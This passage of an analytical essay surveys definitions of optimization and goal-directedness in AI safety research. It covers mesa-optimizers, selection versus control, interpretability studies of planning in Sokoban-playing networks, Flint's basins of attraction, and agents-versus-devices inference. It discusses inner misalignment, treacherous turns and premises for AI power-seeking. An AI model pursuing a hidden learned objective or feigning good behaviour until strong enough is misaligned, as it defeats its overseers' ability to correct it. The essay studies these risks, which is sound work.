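| Scope of the target | What it wants depends on the wider world, so that more power keeps helping | A thermostat in a warm room |
| Scope of the means | It looks for methods outside its usual domain | An oil refinery |
| Priority | Nothing else it values outweighs what it would gain from power | Thorstad, who wants money but won't rob a bank |

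Some arguments require stronger versions of these premises than others. A machine that quietly gathers resources for twenty years needs a goal that lasts that long, but one that does something terrible during a week's work needs a goal that lasts only the week, which could be as modest as finishing on time. Someone who fears the week-long case can therefore assume much less about how long goals last, but has to give a reason to think that the machine would go far outside its normal methods to meet a deadline.

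## Looking for the objective inside the system, 2018 to 2025

Two machines might meet the same deadlines for years, one by working out the consequences of its options and the other by following trained habits. Only the first is likely to find a method its training never covered. Since their behaviour so far is the same, it is natural to look inside them for the difference.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued for looking inside a system for its objective in a 2018 post called "Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers". He was worried that engineers who train a neural network to earn a high reward might unknowingly get one that itself optimizes for a different measure, which has only happened to correlate with the reward. Ideally, they could detect this from the network's code before running it.

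### With and without the part

Filan criticized the idea that a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. His first counterexample was the cap on a bottle of water. The cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so it counts as an optimizer by this test. Yet a cap is just a rigid object made by someone who wanted to keep water in a bottle.

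He conceded that this example does not work against Yudkowsky's definition, because a cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as something with preferences. His second example was his own liver, which is far harder to describe. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine the liver doing anything that would make him much richer. The test therefore implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Alex Flint later claimed in *The ground of optimization* that his own definition resolves both cases.

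As a repair, one commenter suggested calling the cap and the liver "downstream" from an optimizer. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The commenter added that the optimizer has to come earlier in the chain of causes. That rules out the crust, but applying the test now requires us to identify an optimizer first, which was the original problem.

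The test can also miss real optimizers. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a type of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In one such case, a woman decides to shoot a man and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible, although she couldn't have done otherwise. In Filan's version, he plays Go, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Suppose Filan would win 60% of these games and Shin 95%. Removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning by 35 percentage points, but that doesn't mean he is optimizing to lose.

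A commenter replied that anyone who cared only about his side's result would let Shin play, so perhaps the player wants to win *by himself*. Most Go players do want that, but this doesn't help with a player who doesn't know Shin is there. The commenter recognized the problem and gave a more extreme example. A woman who loves paintings has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her overwhelming false evidence that pressing it creates paintings, when it destroys them. An observer who looks only at results will conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. As with Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the observer needs to know what she believes.

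### Bubbles and source code

Filan also objected to definitions that depend on what we can't predict. Suppose we define an optimizer as a system whose behaviour we can't usefully predict mechanically, but can predict by assuming that it nearly maximizes something. Once we have its source code, we can compute its behaviour mechanically, and it no longer counts as an optimizer. One might answer, with Dennett, that it is still useful to assume that a chess program will play well. But we would have to watch the program play to find that out, and Filan wanted a definition partly so that people could avoid running dangerous optimizers.

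Another commenter concluded that optimizers exist only in the mind of an observer who anthropomorphizes them. He compared bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water. The bubbles appear, grow as they move towards lower pressure, split, merge and vanish at the surface. From the outside, this looks much like a bacterium moving towards sugar, growing and dividing. He thought we don't regard bubbles as agents because we know the physics and can make more by turning on the stove. He suggested that if we understood a worm equally well, it might stop looking like an agent too.

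Filan answered that he could understand an upper-confidence-bound algorithm down to the physical level, and build another one, and it would still seem to him to be optimizing. These algorithms address the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. A common version scores each machine as its average payout so far plus √(2 ln *n* / *k*), where *n* is the total number of plays and *k* is the number on that machine. If one machine has paid an average of 0.5 over 90 plays and another 0.4 over 10, their scores are 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82 and 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36, so the algorithm plays the second machine, which it has less information about.

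We understand every step of the algorithm, and it still compares options and picks the one with the highest score. A bacterium also compares things in a very small way, because it registers sugar concentrations and they affect what it does next, while a bubble doesn't compare anything. We can draw that distinction even with complete knowledge of the physics, so ignorance can't be the only reason we treat bacteria and bubbles differently.

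### Search under an explicit objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a definition of the kind Filan wanted and used the bottle cap to explain it. They called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high under an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". The cap doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer, although its designer optimized it. Joar Skalse, a co-author, distinguished two senses of "optimizer", solving a problem and steering the world, and this definition is closer to the first.

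If training produces a network that is an optimizer, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues called the training process the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The rule that the network's search uses is its *mesa-objective*, which no programmer writes. In their example, an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until the agent enters a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

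"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though it is as uninformative as the twitching robot's utility function. A mesa-objective must be represented inside the system, which rules out such cases.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave a reason to expect training to produce optimizers. Suppose an environment has *N* different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization in total. It costs *f*(*x*) bits of this to build a network that can do *x* bits of searching for itself, and training has to spread the rest over all the situations. Each situation then gets

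(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits.

Let *P* be 1,000 and let each bit of searching ability require 20 bits of training. With 10 situations, the total is 100 − *x*, so it is best to build no search. With 100 situations, the total is 10 + 0.8*x*, so it is best to use all the training to build search, which gives 50 bits per situation instead of 10. Search is better whenever there are more than 20 situations, because a network that can search works out each one as it arises. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it assumes that no habit is useful in two different situations. But it explains why they expected search in varied environments and not in noughts and crosses, where a few simple rules give perfect play.

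Evan Hubinger defended the definition on Filan's podcast, AXRP. Filan suggested that it might be easier to predict how a trained network will behave than how it will work, since training selects mostly for behaviour and people know little about what goes on inside networks. Hubinger replied that a network that searches and one that relies on a bundle of habits can behave identically in training and then differently in new situations. Predicting which one training will produce requires considering which internal structures training favours, for example because they are simpler.

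This is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that search is the mechanism to study. In Hubinger's own example, a network is trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marks the end. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, the network might head for the end or for the arrow. It could be searching in either case, but a network that relied on learned habits instead of search could also head for the arrow. Hubinger and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that they ultimately feared optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

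### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), thought the definition covered only one of two kinds of optimization. His example of *selection* was simulated annealing, which can look for a short delivery route by trying a route, measuring it, changing it and trying again. Nobody drives the routes it tries along the way, so a bad one wastes only computing time, and only the final answer matters. His example of *control* was a heat-seeking missile. It flies only one path, and every turn affects where it can go next.

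Demski argued that this difference affects how well we can measure optimization. With selection, the options and the scoring rule are given, so we can compare the result with a randomly chosen option. With control, someone has to decide what else the missile could have done and what an unguided flight would look like. Someone also has to supply a scoring rule if the missile doesn't contain one, which it may not. Demski called this "very subjective". Yudkowsky's measure in bits, which Demski was building on, is therefore much easier to apply to a route-finder than to a missile.

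He then described a series of systems, from inanimate objects to something most people would call an agent:

| System | Corrects for changes | Represents its target | Searches among options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes | Yes, as a temperature setting | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not in any obvious place | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, in a simple model of the world | Probably not |
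| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition. It is also a controller, since every move in a real game counts, and it plays well because it runs a selection process before each move. Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before that point. He also thought that a controller without search might cause serious harm, though not by a *treacherous turn*, in which a machine deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. Using the distinction to connect each mechanism with a particular danger seems better than asking which one is the real optimizer.

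Filan's slot-machine algorithm is hard to classify as either selection or control. Demski classed the bandit problem as control because the gambler keeps or loses the money from every play, but the algorithm chooses each play by comparing scores, as in selection. Each score includes a bonus for uncertainty, so it differs from the payout. It is hard to say from the code alone whether the algorithm's objective is the score or the money.

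### What the definition excludes

Hubinger and colleagues excluded plants, which they described as running heuristics that evolution has selected, and tabular programs like the one Skalse described. Their main example of a mesa-optimizer was humans, produced by evolution. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objected that humans clearly don't meet the definition, because most human optimization is implicit.

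Some trained habits are dangerous in much the same way as a misdirected search. *Malign generalization without internal search* considers an agent that learns a separate heuristic for each kind of situation and switches between them. In a spacecraft landing game, the landing pad might always be red in training, so the agent learns to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is. If the pad is blue one day and a nearby slope is red, the agent could land skilfully on the slope without having a plan or a represented objective. In the discussion, one commenter mentioned ants, which find food by following simple rules about one another. Occasionally these rules make a whole column walk in a circle until the ants die.

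The definition also has trouble with some ordinary mathematics. A one-line program can find 1/√*x* by repeatedly multiplying a guess *y* by 1.5 − *xy*²/2. If *x* is 4 and the first guess is 0.3, the next guesses are 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998, approaching the correct answer, 0.5. A commenter observed that this program minimizes the error |*x* − 1/*y*²|, yet the error appears nowhere in the code, so the program searches without an explicit objective. Another program might minimize *x*² − 6*x* + 10 by algebra, setting the slope, 2*x* − 6, to zero and finding that *x* is 3. This program has an explicit objective, but it doesn't search, at least in the usual sense, because it never tries a second option.

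The same commenter thought that Hubinger and colleagues could have asked for something weaker, an objective that one can deduce fairly easily from the mechanism without simulating the whole run. This covers the square-root program, but what counts as easy depends on the reader, since someone who has never studied calculus would see only a strange multiplication. Another critic argued, and Searle would presumably have agreed, that even recognizing that part of a network models the world and makes plans means taking a stance towards it.

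So whether an objective is "explicitly represented" does again depend on an interpreter. But the interpreter's freedom varies, and researchers have measured it in at least one case.

### A network that plans its moves

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its designers had not given it a model of how the game works or a planning procedure. The network has groups of internal numbers for each square of the board and updates them three times before every move.

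Bush and colleagues said that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for plans, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the network would next step onto the square. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, and did far better than probes given the same square of the board itself.

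The directions Bush and colleagues read out usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes dropped a route that a wall blocked. When they made the network stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions improved, as one would expect if the network was using the time to plan. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans consists of examples and is weaker than the rest.

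Next they tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's internal numbers so that the short route read as unused and the long one as the plan. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes. The figures are the percentages of levels that the network solved by the long route:

| Layer edited | Network's own route, real probe | Network's own route, random probe | Box's route, real probe | Box's route, random probe |
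|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results with random probes varied a lot, but the real probes did better in every column. This bears on the worry about interpreters. Each of the simplest probes has 160 adjustable numbers, and the same 160 work for every square of every level. No such fixed set of labels would make Searle's wall run WordStar, and changing the labels would not affect the wall. An interpreter chose which concepts to look for in the Sokoban network, but the network could have lacked them.

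Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a similar network in more detail. This network, also studied in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), often pauses for a few steps before acting while its plan changes quickly. They found that individual channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board, hold the planned moves in a particular direction. They classed 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan. Wiping those channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. Wiping a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

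Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Some weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

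Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimizers that act as agents do exist. They pointed to the network's planning process and to what they called a learned value function, since the numbers in the network's channels that record a route also determine which route it takes. This value function differs from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step and so favoured short solutions. The numbers don't reflect a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that one tends to connect to the target first.

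The network usually takes short routes, but no part of it scores routes by length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two paths. This is a strong argument for looking inside a network, because understanding the mechanism let them predict how its apparent preference for short routes would fail. It also suggests that "the objective" of a trained network may be partly a score and partly a side effect of how the search runs. If so, the 2019 definition covers only some of what the network is optimizing.

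Finding the search is good evidence that the network chooses moves based on where they lead, which a thermostat doesn't do. But it doesn't show that the network has a goal beyond the level it is playing. The network can only move in four directions, its plans are routes for itself and the boxes, and nothing in either study suggests that it would protect its chance of playing again.

The researchers also had an unusually easy place to look, because the network's internal grid lines up with the squares of the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal. If researchers found no internal search in one of those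 agents, they would still have to rule out trained habits like the spacecraft's.

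## Optimization defined by recovery from disturbance, 2020 to 2026

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined optimization by a system's recovery from disturbance. He left the mechanism open, so it could be a trained habit or an internal search. His *optimizing system* tends to move into a small set of configurations, the target, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. It keeps moving towards the target when something disturbs it on the way.

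Flint imagines sealing a team of builders in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again, and the chamber still ends up containing the house. Scrambling the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough would leave no builders and no house. Flint counts the whole chamber, not just the builders, as the optimizing system, and so doesn't have to say where the optimizer ends and its surroundings begin, which was a difficulty with Yudkowsky's measure in bits.

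### From a ball in a valley to a tree

Flint's simplest physical example is a ball in a valley. It ends up at the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves or pushes it while it rolls. Flint measures a system's *robustness* by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. The ball can absorb changes in position and speed but few others. For example, it would no longer roll if someone reshaped it into a cube.

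Suppose we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop a ball rolling on its own, but the robot can lift the ball over it. The target hasn't changed, but the system now recovers from more kinds of disturbance, so Flint says it optimizes more strongly. It is also more fragile in one respect, because flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot, whereas hardly any change that small would keep a ball from rolling downhill.

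A different tiny change might reverse a sign in the robot's program, so that the robot carries the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a new target and leave it just as robust. His other measure, *duality*, is how clearly we can divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on, as we easily can with the robot and the ball.

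Flint gives a billiard table with balls in motion as an example of a system that does not meet his definition. If someone moves one ball a few inches, the balls come to rest in quite different places, so he concludes that the table is not robust in any dimension. He is right about the balls' positions, but their speeds are robust, because the balls slow down and stop from practically any start, even if someone nudges one of them. The states in which every speed is zero form a tiny set among all the combinations of position and speed. By Flint's own definition, then, the table is an optimizing system whose target is stillness, unless we decide that only the positions matter.

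The definition handles Filan's bottle cap better by excluding it. Water molecules inside the bottle stay there, but nothing brings back one that gets out, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Flint compares the bottle to a rock that stays in one piece on a beach. One commenter worried that the definition would also exclude a very capable AI whose only goal was to keep a chess set in position, if it stopped caring about the set once somebody disturbed it. Its target and basin would be the same, as with the cap. The AI might still qualify as an optimizer if we described the room more fully, since it would turn many arrangements with a hand reaching for the board into a few with no hand nearby.

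Flint declines to say whether Filan's liver is optimizing his bank balance. He thinks the man and the economy around him optimize as one system, and that asking which part does it is like asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Filan replied that a liver obviously optimizes something, since it keeps the body's chemistry steady, but that he was asking whether it optimizes *income*, and he thought it didn't. Flint's answer avoids the absurd conclusion that it does, but doesn't explain why Filan is right. A better explanation is that the liver does nothing to restore the bank balance when it is low.

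A tree is robust without a separate engine. It can lose leaves, branches or even its trunk and still grow back towards full size, although the branches will end up in different places. The tree's DNA isn't a separate engine, because every cell has its own copy and a strand of DNA can't do anything without the cell and the tree around it. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors but doesn't drive the growth of an individual seed. Retargeting the tree, for instance to give it leaves of another shape, would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

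Flint also uses the tree to answer whether an optimizer must have a goal. He classes it as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, while the robot with the ball is both and a network that recognizes faces is neither. He sets aside whether optimization requires an intention, and suggests that we expect to find a central mind in such systems because we imagine that we have one ourselves. The tree is clearly goal-directed in the weak sense, so he must be denying that it is goal-directed in some stronger sense.

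Flint's reason for denying it is not very convincing. One commenter pointed out that trees grow towards light and drop their leaves as the seasons turn, so they seem to respond to a sort of forecast, whether or not they have a separate engine. Another imagined an AI that could survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk. Damage would disable it no more than it would a tree, yet the AI would still be the part doing the optimizing. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

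A reviewer of the essay proposed learning as the missing condition, meaning that an agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a condition like this, the reviewer argued, "optimization risk" would include pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, although these need very different solutions. This seems right, and the condition excludes the oil refinery for the same reason. The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since a tree isn't an AI. The closest example in Flint's essay is a program that computes a square root.

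### Testing the square-root program

The program looks for the lowest point of the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is √2, or about 1.414. At each step it calculates the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves its estimate downhill by 0.001 times that amount:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

From 1.0 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program stops when the slope is almost exactly zero. Flint remarks that most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites an important variable while they are running, whereas this one just starts correcting the new estimate. He writes that the first guess can be "any number whatsoever", and includes every number the computer can represent in the basin. The formula lets us check:

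| Estimate | Next estimate | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 0 | None, because the slope is zero | 0 |
| −20 | 11.84 | √2 |
| 50 | −449.6 | Nowhere, because the estimates keep growing |

The function has another minimum at −√2, which the program finds when it starts from −1. If it starts from 0, a local maximum between the two minima, the slope is zero, so the program halts and returns 0. If it starts from 50, the slope is so steep that the estimate overshoots to −449.6, then to about 363,000, and after a few more steps the numbers are too large for the computer to handle.

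The edge of the basin is about 22.4 from zero. Each step multiplies *x* by 1.008 − 0.004*x*², which is below −1 when *x*² is more than 502. Any start beyond the edge therefore diverges, because each estimate is further from zero than the one before. Any closer start leads to one root or the other, except zero itself and isolated values from which the program jumps exactly to zero. Steps of 0.0001 would move the edge out to about 70.7.

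When Flint discusses gradient descent more generally, he assumes a function with a single valley. That assumption would resolve the problems at −1 and 0, but not the one at 50, because *x*⁴ has only one valley and, with the same step size, the program would go from 50 to −450.

None of this refutes the definition, because the program still has a target and a much wider basin. But it shows that Flint could be wrong about the basin, since which estimates lead to √2 doesn't depend on what anyone expects. Nobody could be wrong in this way about the utility function we made up for the twitching robot, because we wrote it to match whatever the robot did.

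This is true only once we have chosen which variable to disturb. If someone overwrites the step size with 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 5 and then to −455, and never comes back. Flint says that the program is robust only to changes in the estimate, which is a perfectly good variable to choose.

One line of the code calculates the score, (*x*² − 2)², and stores it under the name "objective", but nothing afterwards uses it. Only the line that calculates the slope affects the estimate. If someone changed the 2 in the slope line to a 3, the program would go from 1.0 to √3, about 1.732, while the "objective" line would still give √2 the best score. Anyone who searched the changed program for an explicitly represented objective would find the wrong one. They could find the right one by overwriting the estimate a few times and watching where it went.

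### Size, disturbance and disorder

A target has to be small compared with its basin, but Flint doesn't give a general way to measure their sizes. One commenter showed that this omission is easy to exploit. Suppose we add ten switches to our description of a system, and the system turns them all off at every step. The basin now contains 1,024 times as many configurations, but the target is no bigger, so the system appears to optimize far more strongly. The commenter suggested always using the simplest description, but admitted that the result would probably still depend on the observer's assumptions.

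Flint insists on analysing complete physical systems, down to their atoms, but another commenter objected that the entropy of a closed system doesn't fall. If a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil and spores, the box's atoms can be arranged in more ways at the end than at the beginning. The same is true when the ball settles in the valley, because its energy turns into heat and the valley's atoms can then move in more ways. The final set is smaller only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the atoms.

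Flint noted that every sealed system eventually decays into a uniform gas, and suggested assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. A time limit doesn't help with the mushroom, because its entropy rises from the start. An outside power source helps if the system can also get rid of heat, but then the system is no longer closed.

Whether a drift into disorder counts as optimization also depends on how we measure optimization. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. A critic replied that a process that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizing system. Flint's view is stronger, because hitting a target that covers 99% of the possibilities amounts to only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, of optimization. Death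 is a poor candidate for a living body's target for the same reason, since so many of the body's possible configurations are dead ones.

But how strongly a system optimizes can depend on how we describe it. If we describe a metal bar by its pattern of temperatures, it is a strong optimizing system, because an even temperature is one pattern among a great many and the bar returns to it after someone warms one end. If we describe the bar by its atoms, it is a very weak one, because nearly all of their possible arrangements have an even temperature.

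Flint's essay is inconsistent about satellites. Flint first says that a satellite in orbit does not optimize, because it stays in its new orbit after being pushed. Later he uses a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system stably settles into, and treats the whole loop as the target. The first statement is correct for an ideal orbit, since nothing moves a satellite from a nearby orbit into it.

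One critic explained that a real satellite is more complicated. Atmospheric drag slowly pulls it down, so it tends towards a target state of burnt debris on the Earth's surface. If it has thrusters that hold it in a particular orbit, we can treat that orbit as the target and drag as the disturbance, or the debris as the target and the thrusters as the disturbance. Which target the satellite reaches is a matter of fact, but we decide which forces belong to the system.

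The reviewer who wanted learning also called the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, head for the target. This is correct for a single push to a variable that our description includes. It doesn't cover changes to things the description leaves out, such as building a barrier in the valley, or disturbances that never stop. If someone adds 0.001 to the square-root program's estimate after every step, it settles at about 1.473 instead of 1.414, although no single push takes it anywhere near the edge of the basin. The clause therefore adds something to the definition, but only if we say which disturbances we mean.

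### Eaters and gliders

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar defined Flint's terms more precisely using the Game of Life, the grid world in Dennett's *Real Patterns*. The game suits this purpose because each state determines the next, and its rules don't distinguish an agent from its environment.

Krakovna and Kumar represent a possible agent as a pattern of live squares, *p*, and its surroundings as another pattern, *c*, which they call a context. To combine them, they cut a hole in the context, one square wider all round than the agent's live squares, and put the agent in it. The target, *P*, is a set of states of the whole board. A pattern *p* is *robust* for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if the game reaches a state in *P* at some point whenever it starts with *p* in a context from *C*.

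This scheme treats a disturbance as part of the starting position. We test whether a pattern survives a collision by starting with a glider already heading toward it. The scheme has no separate clause about disturbances, so it avoids the argument about redundancy, but it doesn't cover changes that someone makes from outside while the game is running.

A *block*, a square of four live cells, corresponds to the bottle cap because it stays unchanged until something hits it. A glider corresponds to the satellite because it doesn't return to its old path after a collision redirects it. An *eater* is a small pattern that absorbs gliders arriving from the right direction and then recovers its shape. It corresponds to the ball in the valley because many starting patterns end with the eater alone on the board. For the ball with a robot, Krakovna and Kumar could offer only a hypothetical eater that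 moves around looking for things to consume.

Krakovna and Kumar defined the basin of attraction as the largest set of contexts within which a pattern is robust for a given target. But every pattern has an enormous basin for some target. If the target *P* is the set of all boards that contain the pattern *p* at the start, every context reaches it immediately. An interesting target therefore has to be small. They considered measuring size by counting states, counting live squares, or taking the length of the shortest program that describes the target, but found none clearly correct and left the question open.

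Their requirement that the game reach *P* at some point is also weak, because a pattern that passes through the target and leaves again satisfies it. They noted that one can instead require the game to stay in *P*, and that this makes no difference for targets that the game never leaves.

Krakovna and Kumar corrected one of their examples. They had counted the empty board as an optimizing system because a few stray live squares placed on it die out. They then realized that stray squares also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every such pattern would count by this criterion. One reader accepted this conclusion and compared it to two planets 20 light years away that will collide whatever people do on Earth. The universe as a whole moves reliably towards the collision, but it makes more sense to treat the planets as a separate system. Flint's method of looking at whole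 systems gives no rule for separating them.

The study also suggests a conflict between two of Flint's measures, retargetability and robustness. A pattern that works as a computer is highly retargetable because changing the squares on its input tape makes it compute different things. For the same reason, it is not robust to surroundings that alter the tape. Krakovna and Kumar raised the possibility that systems that are easy to redirect deliberately are also easy to redirect by accident, and asked how general this is.

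Few patterns in the Game of Life are robust. A commenter who knew the game's constructions well wrote that changing almost anything usually makes a pattern disintegrate, and that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single square. The study's one working example of robust optimization is therefore the eater, which, like a ball in a valley, is very unlike a dangerous machine.

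### A ranking in place of a target

Flint's target is a set of states that a system either reaches or doesn't. One reader objected that this doesn't fit someone who wants to travel as fast as possible, because at any speed she will try to go faster. One could instead rank the states and ask whether the system keeps moving up, but Flint was reluctant because we can always find some ranking that a system moves up. He thought that requiring a compact ranking might help, but he wanted a definition that picks out systems that return to their course after being disturbed.

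Alex Altair and Dovetail have tried to build a theory on rankings. *Order-theoretic optimization* uses an ordering of states and an ordering of times to determine whether later states rank higher. Dovetail hopes that such weak assumptions will let it prove theorems that apply to very many systems, including AI systems.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from an AI Safety Camp project, explains why a ranking of states can show that a system is moving up but not how strongly it optimizes compared with another. Suppose one machine quickly brings the world to an excellent state and then lets it decline, while another improves it slowly. To compare them, we have to choose when to look, and the ranking gives no basis for choosing. We can't average the states either, because a ranking gives only their order. Requiring each state to be at least as good as the last would exclude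 any machine that makes the world temporarily worse for a later gain.

Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose that machine A brings about the best of four states half the time and the third best the other half. Machine B brings about the second best 90% of the time and the worst 10% of the time. If the four states, from best to worst, are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, A averages 5.5 and B averages 8.1. If they are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, A still averages 5.5 but B averages only 1.8. Both sets of numbers fit the same ranking, so the ranking can't tell us which machine does better. (It can in some cases. If B's chances were also half and half, A would be better on any numbers that fit.)

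Altair had proposed scoring the states with Yudkowsky's measure in bits. This gives us numbers, but they depend on the reference process that supplies the probabilities:

| How often the reference process reaches the four states, from best to worst | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.2 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 10%, 1%, 79%, 10% | 1.7 bits | 2.9 bits |

The 2024 critique adds that if we sum such scores over time to find the best machine, we are again maximizing a reward, and it questions what the ranking contributed. This objection is too harsh if we only want to know whether a system is moving up the ranking, but it is fair if we want to say that one AI is a stronger optimizer than another, which is usually what matters in arguments about risk. Dovetail accepts the limitation and says that comparing strength would typically need a probability measure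 or even a utility function. The critique suggests looking for conditions under which a ranking of states would also produce a ranking of whole histories, but it doesn't find any.

### The marble and the cat again

Flint's definition is close to Nagel's. Reaching the target from many starting points is what Nagel called plasticity, and recovering from disturbances is what he called persistence. Nagel had to find a way to exclude the marble in the bowl, whereas Flint counts it as a weak case of optimization and measures how much more disturbance the robot can withstand. Flint also avoids the problem that the long series of pendulums posed for Nagel's condition of independence, because he never claims that every optimizing system has a goal.

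Scheffler's cat is a harder case. The house with the cat in it is an optimizing system whose target is a cat at the mousehole. This description holds even if the mouse is dead, because catching a mouse was never part of the target. But we still can't tell from it whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for cream.

Any system that reaches a target also reaches every larger set that contains it. A ball that reaches the bottom of a valley, for example, also reaches the lower half. Krakovna and Kumar's idea of taking the smallest target that fits solves this problem, but it still doesn't show whether a cat that keeps returning to a mousehole is waiting for a mouse. The smallest target that fits the cat's behavior is just a cat at a mousehole. Someone who says the cat is waiting for a mouse expects it to leave if it hears scratching behind another wall, and we can't learn whether it would by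 repeatedly carrying it away and watching it return.

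## Testing a proposed goal by changing the circumstances, 2018 to 2025

Before testing what the cat is waiting for, we can ask whether it helps to ascribe goals to it at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation by comparing Dennett's physical and intentional stances as rival explanations of the same behaviour.

A *device*, in their terms, is a rule that maps inputs directly to actions. An *agent* is a goal plus a planner that works out how to achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer starts with even odds between the two, then calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each explanation, averaging over a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds.

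Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. It can face six kinds of square and has four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The agents have just four possible goals, one for each balloon. Converted from natural logarithms, the costs of describing the triangle's moves are:

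| What the triangle does | Bits needed if it is a device | Bits needed if it is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit saved doubles the odds, so the straight run to a balloon favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. The slow run favours it even more, because a clumsy route to a distant balloon is still hard to explain by reflexes.

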